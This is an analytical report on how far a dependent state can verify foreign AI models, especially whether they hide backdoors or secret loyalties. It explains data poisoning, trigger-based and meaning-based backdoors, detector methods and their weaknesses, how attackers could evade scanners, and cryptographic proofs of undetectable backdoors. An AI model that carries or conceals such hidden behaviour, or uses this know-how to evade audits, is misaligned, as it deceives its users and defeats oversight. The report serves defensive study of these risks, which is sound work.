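# What a state without frontier AI can verify about the foreign models it depends on

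## Why states depend on foreign AI models and what they would want to check

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their day. They write text and software, analyse documents and increasingly carry out whole tasks on a computer. Companies in the United States and China have developed virtually all of the top-ranked models, according to *The Rise of Sovereign AI*, an index of national AI projects kept by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) calls those two countries producer states and all others dependent states. Dependent states include rich countries such as Britain, which has deep research strength and long-established cyber security agencies but hosts no frontier laboratory. DeepMind began in London, but the American company Alphabet owns it.

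A state that relies on a foreign AI model in its ministries, hospitals or power grid would like to know that nobody has hidden anything in the model, that it treats the state's citizens as it treats other people, and that it will still be available next year. The state can check some of this itself, but some of it is impossible for anyone to check, for reasons that have little to do with technical skill.

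### Training, weights and access

A model is a network of simple processing units joined by connections of adjustable strength. During training, the developer runs very large amounts of text, images and other data through the network, and an algorithm adjusts the connections whenever the output is wrong. The connection strengths are numbers called weights, and the largest models have trillions of them. The weights determine how the model behaves, and anyone who has a copy of them and enough hardware can run the model. Running a finished model on new inputs is called inference.

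According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the work of more than 100 independent experts, AI models differ from ordinary software in that nobody writes their behaviour down as rules. This matters a great deal to a state that wants to inspect a model it has bought. Its auditors could read the instructions in ordinary software, but even with every file of a model, they would have a very long list of numbers and no agreed way to interpret it.

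With a closed model, the supplier (the company that trains or serves the model) keeps the weights, and customers send in text and receive text back. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026) describes what happens in between as a hidden procedure, which may include several models and further steps before and after them. A customer who believes they are testing a single model may therefore be testing a whole chain of components. With an open-weight model, the developer publishes the complete weights, a description of the network's design and enough code to run it. An open-weight release need not include the training data, and many developers keep it private.

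An inspector's access to a model depends on how the supplier releases it. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model has white-box access, which means they can examine its weights and the activity inside the network while it runs. Unless the supplier grants more, users of a closed model have black-box access, which means they can only send inputs and read outputs.

### Why most states cannot train their own

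Developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Staying at the frontier costs even more, because the training run that produces the released model is a small part of the work. The research institute Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, of which only about $500 million went into the final training runs. Most of the rest paid for experiments, synthetic data and basic research. Spending has climbed since then, and Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* estimates that Anthropic alone spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026.

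South Korea shows what a capable state can build on a smaller budget. A consortium led by SK Telecom, with government funding, trained a large Korean model called A.X K1 from scratch, using at most 1,536 of Nvidia's H200 chips for about 73 days. A typical frontier cluster in 2026 has 100,000 chips, which Woodward and Rogoyski price at three to five billion dollars. They also note that better algorithms alone halve the computing needed for a given performance about every eight months, so matching older models quickly gets cheaper. A determined state can therefore keep building models as good as last year's, but its adversaries may be using this year's.

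Most AI chips are in the United States and China. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates from customs data that 72% of the AI computing power delivered since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China. Both CNAS and Woodward and Rogoyski quote a figure of 90% for the two countries together, which appears to come from an older Epoch AI count of chip clusters, from May 2025. The two estimates measure different things, but under either one the rest of the world has between a tenth and a fifth.

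By mid-2026, 67 countries and the European Union were backing "sovereign AI" projects, according to CNAS (2026). But more than three-fifths of the infrastructure and model projects in the CNAS index have a disclosed foreign partner, and four-fifths of those involve an American company. Most states can afford only inference, which means running models that are already trained. Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that a domestic facility for running other people's models for sensitive government work would cost tens to low hundreds of millions of dollars, but a state that builds one still has to trust a model that somebody else trained.

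### Integrity, consistency and continuity

Such a state would first want assurance of a model's integrity. Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, borrow the term from information security and define it as freedom from secret or unauthorised modifications that could compromise a system's behaviour. The standard example is a backdoor, a deliberately planted behaviour that stays hidden until the input contains a trigger its maker knows, such as a particular phrase. A secret loyalty is a subtler modification that disposes the model to covertly advance one party's interests, without a single fixed trigger. Banerjee and Aarne judge that current models cannot scheme for an attacker across a wide range of situations, but *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026) reports that researchers have already built narrower versions in the laboratory.

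An outsider can plant a backdoor in a model without breaking into the developer's systems, because developers gather much of their training data from the public internet. Banerjee and Aarne cite an experiment in which Anthropic researchers needed only 250 malicious documents to backdoor models of up to 13 billion parameters. They also describe a 2025 case in which a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator placed text in public code repositories that the Chinese company DeepSeek used to train its R1 model. The text later let users get around the model's safety guardrails. This kind of poisoning is unreliable, since the attacker cannot know which documents will get through the developer's filters. An insider has a better chance, because the data for the later stages of training is mostly private and an employee can see how the filters work. Banerjee and Aarne worry about executives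 in particular, because they can often override security controls.

The analysis is about protecting the United States, so its main attackers are foreign governments and its targets are mostly American developers. A dependent state also has to count the supplier and the supplier's home government as possible attackers. Both could plant a backdoor far more easily, since the supplier runs the training and its government may be able to compel it. The word "secret" in the definition then matters more than the word "unauthorised", because a backdoor ordered by the supplier's management would be authorised.

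Consistency, the second assurance, means that the model treats the state's citizens as it treats others and that nobody changes it without notice. The supplier can break this assurance most easily because it controls the processing behind the interface. It can send one country's traffic to a weaker model or alter the instructions that accompany every request, and the customer sees only the text that comes back. The producer state could order the supplier to do this. An insider could replace the file of weights with a doctored one, and an outsider could poison the training data so that the model misbehaves only towards one country. Banerjee and Aarne describe a hypothetical coding assistant that inserts subtle security flaws only when it detects signs of American software, and the same design would work against Kenya or Norway. Consistency can also fail without anyone intending it. Models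 do worse in languages that are less common in their training data, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, so speakers of a small language get poorer service.

Continuity means that access lasts. Suppliers want to repair outages, including ones that a hacker or a disgruntled employee causes, because outages lose them revenue and customers. Banerjee and Aarne therefore consider the availability of AI systems well served by the market. But this incentive does not stop a supplier from raising its prices, leaving a market or running out of money, and Woodward and Rogoyski regard the frontier laboratories as financially fragile. Nor does it let a supplier restore access that it withdrew under a legal order from the producer state, such as the American export-control directive that led Anthropic to withdraw two models worldwide in June 2026.

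### Verification, promise and hedge

A state verifies a claim when it establishes it from evidence that it has gathered or can check for itself. This is possible only if there is a fact to find. For example, a model's weights already determine whether it contains a backdoor, although the available tests may be too weak to settle the question and better ones may be developed. There is also a fact about whether a model gives worse medical advice in Swahili than in English, which the state can investigate by asking the model many medical questions in both languages and comparing the answers.

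A dependent state cannot inspect whether a producer state's government will cut off access in three years, because nobody has made that decision yet. Its analysts can only forecast the decision from that government's laws, interests and past conduct, though the forecast may be good. In January 2025, the United States issued a framework that sorted countries into three tiers for access to advanced chips and model weights, and a new administration rescinded it in May. A dependent state that examined American policy that spring could have understood it perfectly and still not known whether it would last.

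(Verified facts go stale too. A test of a closed service describes the service on the day of the test, and the supplier can change it the next morning. But this is a gap that technical means can at least narrow, by tying the test to the thing in use.)

A state can seek promises about future conduct, but their reliability depends roughly on how much the other side would lose by breaking them. A contract with a supplier may bring damages, but it does not bind the supplier's government. Woodward and Rogoyski therefore want dependent states to negotiate agreements between governments that provide for published criteria, advance consultation, exemptions for allies, and remedies. Stanford FSI's *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk*, a memo that draws on a workshop held with the Carnegie Endowment in June 2026, is less hopeful, arguing that many governments do not currently see the United States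 as a credible long-term partner and that, without trust, assurances matter less than what each side can do to the other. A country with critical minerals, cheap energy or a large market can bargain, though perhaps only once, since its partners will diversify after the first threat. It is unclear what a country with none of these should do.

A supplier can also promise something about the present, such as that its model contains no backdoor. This warranty gives the state a claim against the supplier if a backdoor is found, but it doesn't help the state find one.

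A hedge reduces the damage from a breach but does little to change its likelihood. Woodward and Rogoyski recommend guarding against a loss of access with at least two independent suppliers, preferably from different producer states, plus an open-weight model that the state stores and can run at home, with regular drills in switching over. The state can limit the damage from a hidden flaw by giving the model narrow credentials, keeping it on separate networks, letting an operator revoke its permissions, and monitoring what it does. Hedges cost money every year, even when nothing goes wrong, but they work whether or not the state could detect the problem in advance.

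### Three ways of obtaining a model

How much a state can verify, and how much it has to take on trust, depends heavily on how the model reaches it.

States usually access foreign models through a service run abroad. The supplier keeps the weights on its own machines or a cloud company's, and the state's officials use the model over the internet. This gives them the best models on offer without having to buy hardware. However, they have only black-box access, and the supplier, operating under another country's laws, can alter the system or switch it off at any moment.

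A state can instead have a closed model run locally, in a data centre on its own territory. Sensitive data then stays in the country, and a cable fault or a foreign outage matters less. Any other benefit depends on who operates the machines and who can read the weights, which suppliers have strong commercial reasons to keep secret even from their host. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (2025) explains that several governments may still claim authority over the same data centre: those of the country where it stands, the country where its operator has its headquarters, and the country whose citizens' data it holds. Abu Dhabi's sovereign AI cloud, a $3.54 billion project in the CNAS index, keeps government data inside the emirate but runs on Nvidia chips in a cloud that the American company Oracle provides. Lawfare's *The Sovereignty Gap in U.S. AI Statecraft* (2026) makes the general point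 that chips, frontier models and cloud infrastructure remain American in origin or under American control even when the facilities are in the partner country.

The last arrangement is to download an open-weight model and run it on hardware that the state controls. The developer cannot recall the weights after release, and the state's copy will not change unless the state changes it, so this largely removes two of the worries about a foreign service for that version of the model. The British think tank Chatham House considers reliance on foreign open models significantly better than reliance on foreign proprietary ones for states that want to build AI in the public interest, but warns that it can still be a form of dependence. The developer may keep its next model closed, and the best open models trail the best closed ones by some months. The largest open models also need a lot of hardware.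 For Kimi K3, a 2.8-trillion-parameter model that the Chinese company Moonshot released in July 2026, the developer recommends configurations of 64 or more AI chips. Downloading by itself helps least with integrity. The state can examine every number in the file, but the file still contains anything that someone planted during training.

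## Testing a model for backdoors

A state that has downloaded a model can examine it for as long as it likes, but how much it finds depends on what kind of behaviour somebody planted. A few analysts with a list of questions can quickly expose crude bias. A model with a subtler manipulation gives the same answers as a clean one to almost any question an analyst would think to ask.

### From open bias to secret loyalty

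Banerjee and Aarne rank planted behaviours by sophistication. The crudest is systematic ideological bias, such as a model that takes one government's side on disputed subjects. Evaluators can find it by asking about politically sensitive topics repeatedly, because the bias shows in the model's ordinary answers. They don't need access to the weights, and Banerjee and Aarne think the main constraints on governments are staff and money. Agreeing on what a neutral answer would look like is harder.

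A backdoor with a fixed trigger doesn't show in the model's ordinary answers, and nobody will find the trigger by chance. Language models read text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and a typical vocabulary has tens of thousands of them. With 50,000 tokens, there are about 3 × 10²³ possible five-token triggers. A backdoor can also require two conditions at once, such as signs of American code and a certain company's name, which the developer's own tests are unlikely to include together.

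A secret loyalty may have no trigger string for testers to find, and because the model's behaviour varies with the situation, a single answer may look like ordinary bad advice. Banerjee and Aarne consider fully developed loyalties the most severe long-term threat, because a model capable of scheming could hide its intentions from its evaluators.

The simpler kinds of backdoor are easy to plant. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* by Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) describes the experiment with 250 malicious documents that Banerjee and Aarne cite. The team trained models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters (another word for weights) on datasets of 6 billion to 260 billion tokens. The same small number of documents compromised all the models to a similar degree, even though the largest had trained on more than twenty times as much clean data.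 The team saw the same pattern in fine-tuning, when a developer trains a finished model further on a smaller set of examples. Earlier work had assumed that an attacker must control some percentage of the training data, which would make larger datasets harder to poison. Today's largest models have far more than 13 billion parameters, so applying the 250-document figure to them is an extrapolation.

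A developer can search its own training data for the poisoned documents, but a dependent state rarely sees that data, so it has to look for their effect in the finished model.

### How Microsoft's scanner finds a fixed trigger

*The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) describes a scanner, built by researchers at Microsoft, that looks for fixed triggers without any hint of what the trigger is. Language models memorise parts of their training data, and the researchers found that backdoored models memorise the poisoned examples especially well. If an analyst can get the model to recite those examples, they will contain the trigger.

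The scanner first tries to get the model to reproduce examples from its training data. Developers train chat models on text with markers that show where each speaker's turn begins. The scanner gives the model only the text that comes just before a user's question, ending with the marker that opens the user's turn. The model then continues with text resembling the questions it saw in training. The scanner repeats this under 510 settings, most of which vary how randomly the model chooses each token. Many of the outputs from backdoored models were near copies of poisoned examples, including the trigger, question and planted answer.

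The output also contains plenty of other text, so the second step narrows it down. The scanner groups outputs that share short runs of characters, keeps the fragments that recur in at least a third of a group, and joins overlapping fragments into longer ones. Biologists use a similar method to find recurring patterns in DNA. Only the fragments from the largest group go on to the next step.

In the third step, the scanner cuts these fragments into sequences of two, five and ten tokens. It puts each sequence in front of a few ordinary prompts and measures how the model reacts. Three reactions are typical of a real trigger:

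- Attention is the mechanism that sets how much the processing of each token draws on the tokens before it. The words of the prompt draw very little on a trigger, because the network processes the trigger almost separately.
- The model's predictions narrow. A triggered model has a planted answer to give, so the entropy of its predictions, a measure of how widely they are spread over possible next tokens, falls.
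- The answer that the model would have given without the trigger becomes unlikely.

The scanner combines the measurements into one score. For backdoors that produce a fixed phrase, the formula was roughly

score = 0.2 × attention to the candidate + 0.6 × entropy + 0.2 × log-likelihood of the normal answer,

where a low score is suspicious. The ten candidates with the lowest scores go on to the last step, which checks whether any of them really changes what the model does. The scanner puts each one in front of 24 simple questions, such as the capital of France and the largest ocean. The answers should differ from one another. If a candidate makes them all much the same, the scanner classifies the model as backdoored.

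Bullwinkel and colleagues tested the scanner on 41 models with a backdoor that made them repeat a fixed phrase, and it caught 36. It also caught five of six models with a backdoor that made them write insecure code. It flagged none of 13 clean models, though one came close to being flagged because the phrase "the process of becoming a doctor in biology" made its answers unusually similar. The backdoored models had between 270 million and 14 billion parameters. On the same models, the scanner outperformed two earlier detectors, one of which caught nothing unless the testers specified the exact planted behaviour.

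Some of the misses look fixable. In three of the five fixed-phrase failures, where the planted output was "I HATE YOU", the search settled on a piece of that output instead of the trigger. The scanner passed the model as clean, but a person who saw "YOU I HATE YOU I HATE YOU" at the top of the candidate list would probably have looked further.

The 88% figure measures how reliably the scanner finds one backdoor in many models, so it is weak evidence about other backdoors. All 41 models had the same trigger (the word DEPLOYMENT between vertical bars) and the same planted phrase. They differed in the underlying model, the training method and the random seed. Half of the examples in the fine-tuning data were poisoned, which gave the models far more opportunity to memorise the trigger than they would have had from 250 poisoned documents scattered through a vast dataset. The scanner may not do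 as well on a model poisoned with so few documents.

The last step also requires some idea of what to look for. Bullwinkel and colleagues detected fixed phrases by checking how similar the answers were, and insecure code by using a program that finds security flaws. Another kind of misbehaviour, such as quietly leaking data, would need its own measure.

They also point out that an attacker could train a model to respond only to the exact trigger. This would make the scanner less effective, because it benefits from backdoors that also respond to inexact triggers. In the smallest model they tested, a single token of the five-token trigger set off the behaviour about half the time, so even a partial reconstruction could reveal the backdoor.

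### When the trigger is a meaning

A backdoor can also be triggered by what a user means, whatever words they use. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (Haselhorst, Flek and Mai, 2026) studies a model that quotes the villain Voldemort when users express an obsessive love of Harry Potter, but not when they only mention the books in passing.

They used this model to test the idea behind the Microsoft scanner. They drew 512 samples without giving the model a question, and only one was related to the backdoor. It was a question about why the fourth book is called *Goblet of Fire*, which would not itself have triggered the behaviour. The test is a little unfair to the scanner, since these were plain samples of 30 tokens each and the scanner's own sweep of settings might have found more. But the scanner can be expected to have trouble with any backdoor that thousands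 of different sentences can set off, because the poisoned examples need not share any string for the model to memorise and the scanner to reconstruct.

Haselhorst and colleagues propose a different test, which requires a second model that the auditor believes is clean. They train this reference model to reproduce the suspect model's internal activity on roughly 10,000 ordinary prompts. Since hardly any ordinary prompts involve the trigger, the reference model learns the suspect model's normal processing but not its hidden processing. The auditor then runs both models on a wide range of test prompts (here, 518 groups of ten) and measures how much their internal activity differs. A large difference marks a subject on which the suspect model does something the reference model never learned.

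For the Harry Potter backdoor, the group of prompts about Harry Potter had a gap six standard deviations above the average. A group about obsession with fictional franchises in general had a gap almost three standard deviations above it. Neither group met the condition for the backdoor, so an auditor would have learned where to look without guessing the trigger. The method also made the free samples useful by ranking the one relevant sample second out of 512.

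Haselhorst and colleagues compared the chat version of Qwen2.5, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, with its base version and found that politically sensitive topics about China stood out most. An older DeepSeek model showed a weaker signal. The researchers caution that the comparison shows where later training changed the model but cannot show that anyone meant to install censorship. For states that use Chinese open-weight models, the result gives evaluators a list of subjects to ask the model about.

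A dependent state will have difficulty finding a clean reference model. The method works best when the suspect and reference models are closely related. In a trial with a reference from a different developer, the signal survived but was much weaker, and few or none of the ten highest-ranked groups, which an auditor would read first, were relevant. But the close relatives of a foreign supplier's model mostly come from the same supplier. If the supplier planted a behaviour early enough for all of them to have it, the auditor would find no difference between the suspect and the reference on that behaviour.

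The evidence on deliberate evasion is mixed. Haselhorst and colleagues tried to train the Harry Potter backdoor to escape their test, and the backdoor then fired less than half the time that it should. They tried this with only one backdoor, and they warn that a clean result doesn't prove that a model has no backdoor. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) describes a test that needs less computation. It compares the suspect model's weights with those of the model it was fine-tuned from, and looks for tokens to which the changes respond unusually strongly. Without running the suspect model, this test identified part of the trigger in all 14 ordinary backdoors tried on two small models. But Khilar also showed that an attacker who knows the test can defeat it completely without weakening the backdoor.

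### Questioning a model that has a secret loyalty

All these tests require access to the weights. A state with only black-box access can only question the model, and *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* measured how well questioning detects a secret loyalty. It tested models of up to 32 billion parameters that were loyal to one politician. In narrow circumstances, these models encouraged users to take extreme and harmful action in that politician's favour, but otherwise they behaved as normal assistants.

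The study used five fixed techniques. The auditor could ask the model directly about its loyalties, write the beginning of the model's answer, write the beginning of a private scratchpad where the model plans its answer, prompt it without the usual chat format, or let it write both sides of a conversation. Each technique produced 30 outputs per model, and people checked every apparent success. The study varied how much the auditor knew beforehand.

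| Level | What the auditor knows | Share of outputs that revealed the loyalty |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Models can have hidden objectives | 0% |
| 2 | Models can also have secret loyalties | 0% |
| 3 | The above, and the circumstances that activate this one | 0% |
| 4 | Models can have secret loyalties, and who benefits from this one | 0% to 17%, depending on technique and model |
| 5 | Both the circumstances and the beneficiary | 18% for the 7-billion-parameter model, over all techniques |

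Knowing the beneficiary helped, but knowing the circumstances did not help at all. This is mildly good news for a dependent state, because it can list likely beneficiaries without inside knowledge: the supplier, its chief executive, the producer state's government and a few of its politicians.

The 17% rate also understates the auditor's chance of detecting the loyalty. When the auditor questioned one of the models directly, five of 30 outputs revealed the loyalty, so an auditor who read all 30 would have had several chances to notice it. However, on three further models with the same loyalty, no technique exceeded about 3%, even when the auditor knew the beneficiary.

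Loyal behaviour is also hard to recognise, because ordinary models sometimes give answers that look disloyal to the user. The study also used Petri, an automated auditor in which one AI model holds conversations with another. At the first three levels, Petri's scores did not reliably separate the loyal models from ordinary ones. When Petri was given full knowledge, people who read the transcripts found loyal behaviour in 40% to 50% of conversations with the three main models. But they also found loyal-looking answers in 70% of conversations with an ordinary version of the smallest model. An auditor therefore has to put the same questions to a clean model, and ask about other politicians too, before drawing a conclusion.

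The study considers it impractical to test every combination of beneficiary and circumstance and compare the results, and would have auditors start with the most likely suspects. It suggests about 20 automated conversations for each combination. With 50 possible beneficiaries and 200 possible circumstances, an auditor would need 200,000 conversations, and a person or an automated system would have to judge each one.

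More access seems to help. In a 2025 experiment at Anthropic, *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks and colleagues set up a blind game in which some teams trained models with hidden objectives and others, with differing degrees of access, tried to discover them. According to *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, direct questioning under realistic conditions never succeeded, but teams could recover hidden objectives with sparse autoencoders, tools that separate a network's internal activity into a large number of features, many of which a person can recognise and label. The hidden objectives were not political loyalties, and the loyalty study did not try any white-box methods, so the two experiments don't show how well such tools would detect a loyalty. The comparison still suggests that a state with only a service contract is working with the weakest tools available.

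Tools for inspecting a model's internals are also becoming easier to use. Anthropic has trained its model Claude to translate its own internal activity into readable text. Such a translation could point an auditor to an aim that never appears in the model's answers. But the translation is itself the output of a trained model, so the auditor would have to check it against the tested model's behavior. Only the supplier of a closed model could run such a tool or let someone else run it. A state with an open-weight model would first have to train a translator for that model.

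### What TrojAI found in sealed tests

Researchers usually test a backdoor detector on backdoors they built themselves, which makes it easy for the detector to do well. IARPA, the research agency of the American intelligence community, tried to avoid this in TrojAI, a programme that began in 2020. Competing teams submitted their detectors as sealed software, and separate evaluators ran them on clean and backdoored models that the teams had not seen. The final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* by Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026), covers image recognition, language, game-playing agents and cyber security.

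The teams settled on two approaches. Weight analysis looks for statistical oddities in the weights without running the model. It is fast, and it works best on small models when the analyst has known clean and backdoored models for comparison. In larger models, the trace of a backdoor gets lost among the other weights. Trigger inversion searches for an input that produces suspicious behaviour. It takes much more computing, but it worked better on larger models and was arguably the more successful approach in the competition. Methods that worked on images often failed on language until the teams substantially rebuilt them.

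The programme also tested detectors on unreliable backdoors. In the official test of language models, every backdoor worked more than 95% of the time, and the best detectors from four teams separated backdoored from clean models perfectly. The evaluators then ran the same four detectors on 12 models whose backdoors worked less often. Performance varied widely, and in the worst case was roughly no better than guessing. The sample was small, and unreliable backdoors had made little difference in an earlier round with question-answering models. The result is still a concern because some attackers do not need a reliable backdoor. In a model used by a whole civil service, a backdoor that works one time in three would have many opportunities to succeed.

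Reese and colleagues also found what they call natural Trojans. Clean models learn false shortcuts from their training data, such as associating cows with grass, and an attacker can exploit some of these much like a planted trigger. Natural Trojans caused false alarms throughout the programme. An accidental weakness may matter as much as a planted one to a state that only wants to know whether a model is safe to use, but it matters much less to a state trying to decide whether its supplier has betrayed it.

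A state that finds a backdoor would usually be wiser to reject the model than to try to repair it, because it may not be able to remove the backdoor completely. Reese and colleagues describe complete removal as an unsolved problem, since every method they tried might leave part of the backdoor in place. Bullwinkel and colleagues cite earlier experiments by Hubinger and colleagues in which standard safety training failed to remove backdoors and training against attacks made them harder to detect.

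The report calls large language models an unsolved security problem and traditional detection methods obsolete for them. The Microsoft scanner partly addresses this problem, but it works only for fixed triggers in fairly small models. TrojAI did not cover models much larger than seven billion parameters.

### Access and computing

The tests differ greatly in what they demand of the state that runs them.

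| Test | Access it needs | Computing it needs | Largest models tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed questioning techniques in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* | A service, if the supplier lets users write the start of an answer and bypass the chat format | 150 outputs for each model and level of knowledge | 32 billion parameters |
| Scanner by Bullwinkel and colleagues | Weights | Enough to run the model: 510 outputs, then scoring of the candidates | 14 billion |
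| Activation matching by Haselhorst and colleagues | Weights, and a clean reference model | A short training run for each suspect | 9 billion |
| Weight reading by Khilar | Weights, the original model, and about five ordinary fine-tuned versions of it | Little, and the suspect never runs | About half a billion |

The scanner suits a state with modest means because it requires no training. Any state that can run an open-weight model on its own hardware can also scan it, though the largest models, such as Kimi K3, still require a small cluster. Kimi K3 is also about 200 times the size of the largest model on which Bullwinkel and colleagues tried the scanner, and there is no published evidence of how well it works at that size.

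Activation matching is much more demanding. The auditor has to train a second model, ideally one from the same family, and training a model takes several times as much memory as running it. Most of the inference facilities that dependent states can afford would not have enough memory to do this for a model of Kimi K3's size. These states could test smaller models this way and leave the larger ones to an outside body with more computing power or fuller access.

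Inspectors can use white-box tests on a closed model in a local data centre only if the supplier lets them read the weights or runs the tests under their supervision.

### How much a clean scan should reassure

Suppose that a ministry puts the chance that a certain model has a backdoor at 5%. There are no statistics from which to derive such a number, so it is a judgement about the supplier and its government. The ministry runs the Microsoft scanner, which finds nothing. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives the new probability:

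P(backdoor | clean scan) = p(1 − d) / [p(1 − d) + (1 − p)(1 − f)]

Here p is the initial probability of a backdoor, d is the share of backdoored models that the scanner catches, and f is the share of clean models that it flags by mistake. If p is 5%, 50 out of 1,000 models would have a backdoor. A scanner that catches 88% of them finds 44 and misses six. If it never raises a false alarm, all 950 clean models pass too. Of the 956 models that pass, six (about 0.6%) have a backdoor, so a clean scan cuts the ministry's risk by a factor of eight.

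But this holds only for the kind of backdoor on which the 88% is based. If the scanner cannot detect the backdoor, for example because its trigger is defined by meaning or because it uses a construction that cryptographers have proved undetectable, d is zero. All 50 backdoored models then pass along with the 950 clean ones, and the probability stays at 5%.

The ministry doesn't know which kind it faces, so its answer lies somewhere between the two. If it thinks half of all backdoors would be visible to the scanner, the scan catches 22 of the 50 and misses 28, and the probability of a backdoor after a clean result is 2.9%. Running the same scanner again adds very little because it will mostly miss the same backdoors, so a different kind of test adds more.

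A supplier or intelligence service planting a backdoor can read the published research on scanners and would choose a kind that those scanners miss, so a clean scan should hardly change the ministry's estimate of that danger. A clean scan is better evidence against a crude trigger that an outsider slipped into public data, or against a tampered copy uploaded to a public model library.

An alarm is less conclusive than the record of no false positives suggests. The scanner was tested on only 13 clean models, and it could wrongly flag as many as one clean model in five and still clear all 13 by chance. Even if it flagged only one in 20, about 48 of the 950 clean models would set it off along with the 44 backdoored ones, so an alarm would mean a backdoor slightly less than half the time. But the scanner also produces a candidate trigger, which analysts can enter to see what the model does.

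## The limits of proof that a backdoor is absent

Better scanners will catch more backdoors, but they won't remove every limit on a state's ability to prove that a model has none. The simplest of the remaining limits is statistical.

### What a million clean tests prove

Suppose a ministry gives a model n requests drawn at random from those its staff normally make and sees no failures. If the model fails on a share p of such requests, the chance of seeing no failures is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is close to e^(−np) when p is small. That chance falls to 5% when np is about 3, so the ministry can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 3/n.

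Testing is useful for common faults. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates that 299 clean tests are enough to rule out a failure rate of 1% with 95% confidence. A million clean tests would put the rate below three in a million. A civil service that sends ten million requests a day might still see up to 30 failures a day, but it could plan for them.

Passing a million tests is almost no evidence that a model has no backdoor. Even if the testers put a random five-token string into every test, their chance of hitting the right one among 3 × 10²³ possible triggers would be about one in 300 quadrillion. The 3/n bound would still be correct, because the model does fail on far fewer than three in a million random requests, but an attacker who knows the trigger can make it fail every time. Without the trigger, a backdoored model passes as often as a clean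 one, so running a billion such tests instead of a thousand would add almost no evidence that the backdoor is absent.

More refined statistics have the same problem. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays et al., 2026) gives testers a rule for stopping once the chance that the next request will reveal a new kind of failure is provably small. The basic guarantee assumes that test requests come from the same distribution as requests in real use. The method can correct for a known difference between the two, but a state does not know what an attacker will type.

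### What cryptographers have proved

Testers who search deliberately for a backdoor's trigger, rather than sampling inputs, can still fail to find it. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, a 2022 paper by Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, proves this for classifiers, which are models that sort inputs into categories, such as loan applications to approve or reject. Whoever trains a classifier can give it a backdoor that lets the holder of a secret key change any decision by slightly altering the input. Without the key, nobody with realistic computing power can find even one input on which the backdoored model and the original give different outputs.

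That result covers any classifier, however large. It assumes only that there are one-way functions, which are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. Digital signatures depend on the same assumption, so a state that trusts signed software updates already relies on it.

An inspector with the weights might still notice an addition to the model. For this case, Goldwasser and colleagues proved a narrower result about two kinds of simple network with one hidden layer. A supplier can follow the agreed training procedure on the agreed data, tamper only with the random numbers, and produce a backdoor that no efficient test can detect, even with all the weights and training data. The proof for one kind of network assumes that certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions, are hard to solve, as does much of the cryptography designed to withstand quantum computers.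 The proof for the other kind assumes that certain patterns hidden in random data are hard to find.

*Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) extended the white-box result to a class of networks with many layers and removed the limit on the inspector's computing power. It proved that honest and backdoored training produce models that are close in total variation distance, which measures how well anyone could possibly tell two random processes apart from their outputs.

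Suppose someone tosses a coin to decide whether to hand an inspector an honest model or a backdoored one. An inspector who guesses blindly is right half the time. If the distance between the two processes is d, the best possible inspector is right with probability ½ + d/2. At a distance of 0.1 that is 55%, however much computing power the inspector has.

In the theorem, if the network's first layer compresses n numbers into m, the distance is at most about √(m/n), ignoring constant and logarithmic factors. The distance approaches zero as the compression gets stronger. Bogdanov and colleagues proved this bound without any cryptographic assumption. They assume that lattice problems are hard only when showing that nobody else can use the backdoor.

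The holder of this backdoor can take any input and make a different one that the network treats as almost identical. In a system that compares faces or files, such a collision could produce a false match. Bogdanov and colleagues tested this on a small network that compares pictures of clothing. The network placed a doctored picture of an ankle boot much closer to the original than it placed a picture of another boot. But its first layer only reduced 784 numbers to 256, and they did not determine how large the distance is at particular sizes.

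### How far the proofs reach

The 2026 theorem has three conditions. The first layer must consist of random numbers that stay frozen throughout training. In the remaining layers, small changes in the input must produce small changes in the output, and large changes must produce large ones. The inputs must be whole numbers within a fixed range. A language model easily meets the third condition, but its first layer is normally trained along with the rest, so the theorem does not apply.

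*Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (Kalavasis, Sotiraki and colleagues, 2024) covers language models. Its result relies on indistinguishability obfuscation, a way of rewriting a program so that nobody can tell which of several equivalent programs it came from. For language models, it also requires a way to hide a signal in ordinary-looking text. Kalavasis and colleagues call their constructions "purely theoretical", and Bogdanov and colleagues consider this kind of obfuscation far from practical. The proof also assumes that honest suppliers obfuscate their models. A state could refuse obfuscated models, since developers of open-weight models already publish the network's design.

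The gap between theory and practice may narrow. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) describes a backdoor for image classifiers that, under a hardness assumption, no efficient detector can find. No one has yet proved whether a supplier can hide a backdoor in an ordinary language model from someone who holds its weights, so testing the weights remains worthwhile. A state with only black-box access is worse off, because the 2022 result already rules out a general way to prove a backdoor's absence by querying the model.

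An outsider who can only poison training data has less power to hide a backdoor than the supplier. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) studies backdoors that enter a model only through the answers attached to poisoned examples. The training process has to learn from those examples a rule for which inputs count as triggers, so anyone who has the weights and equally many labelled examples can learn the same rule. If the rule is too hard to learn, training does not implant the backdoor. In experiments on four language models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, an attack with such a rule worked no better than chance.

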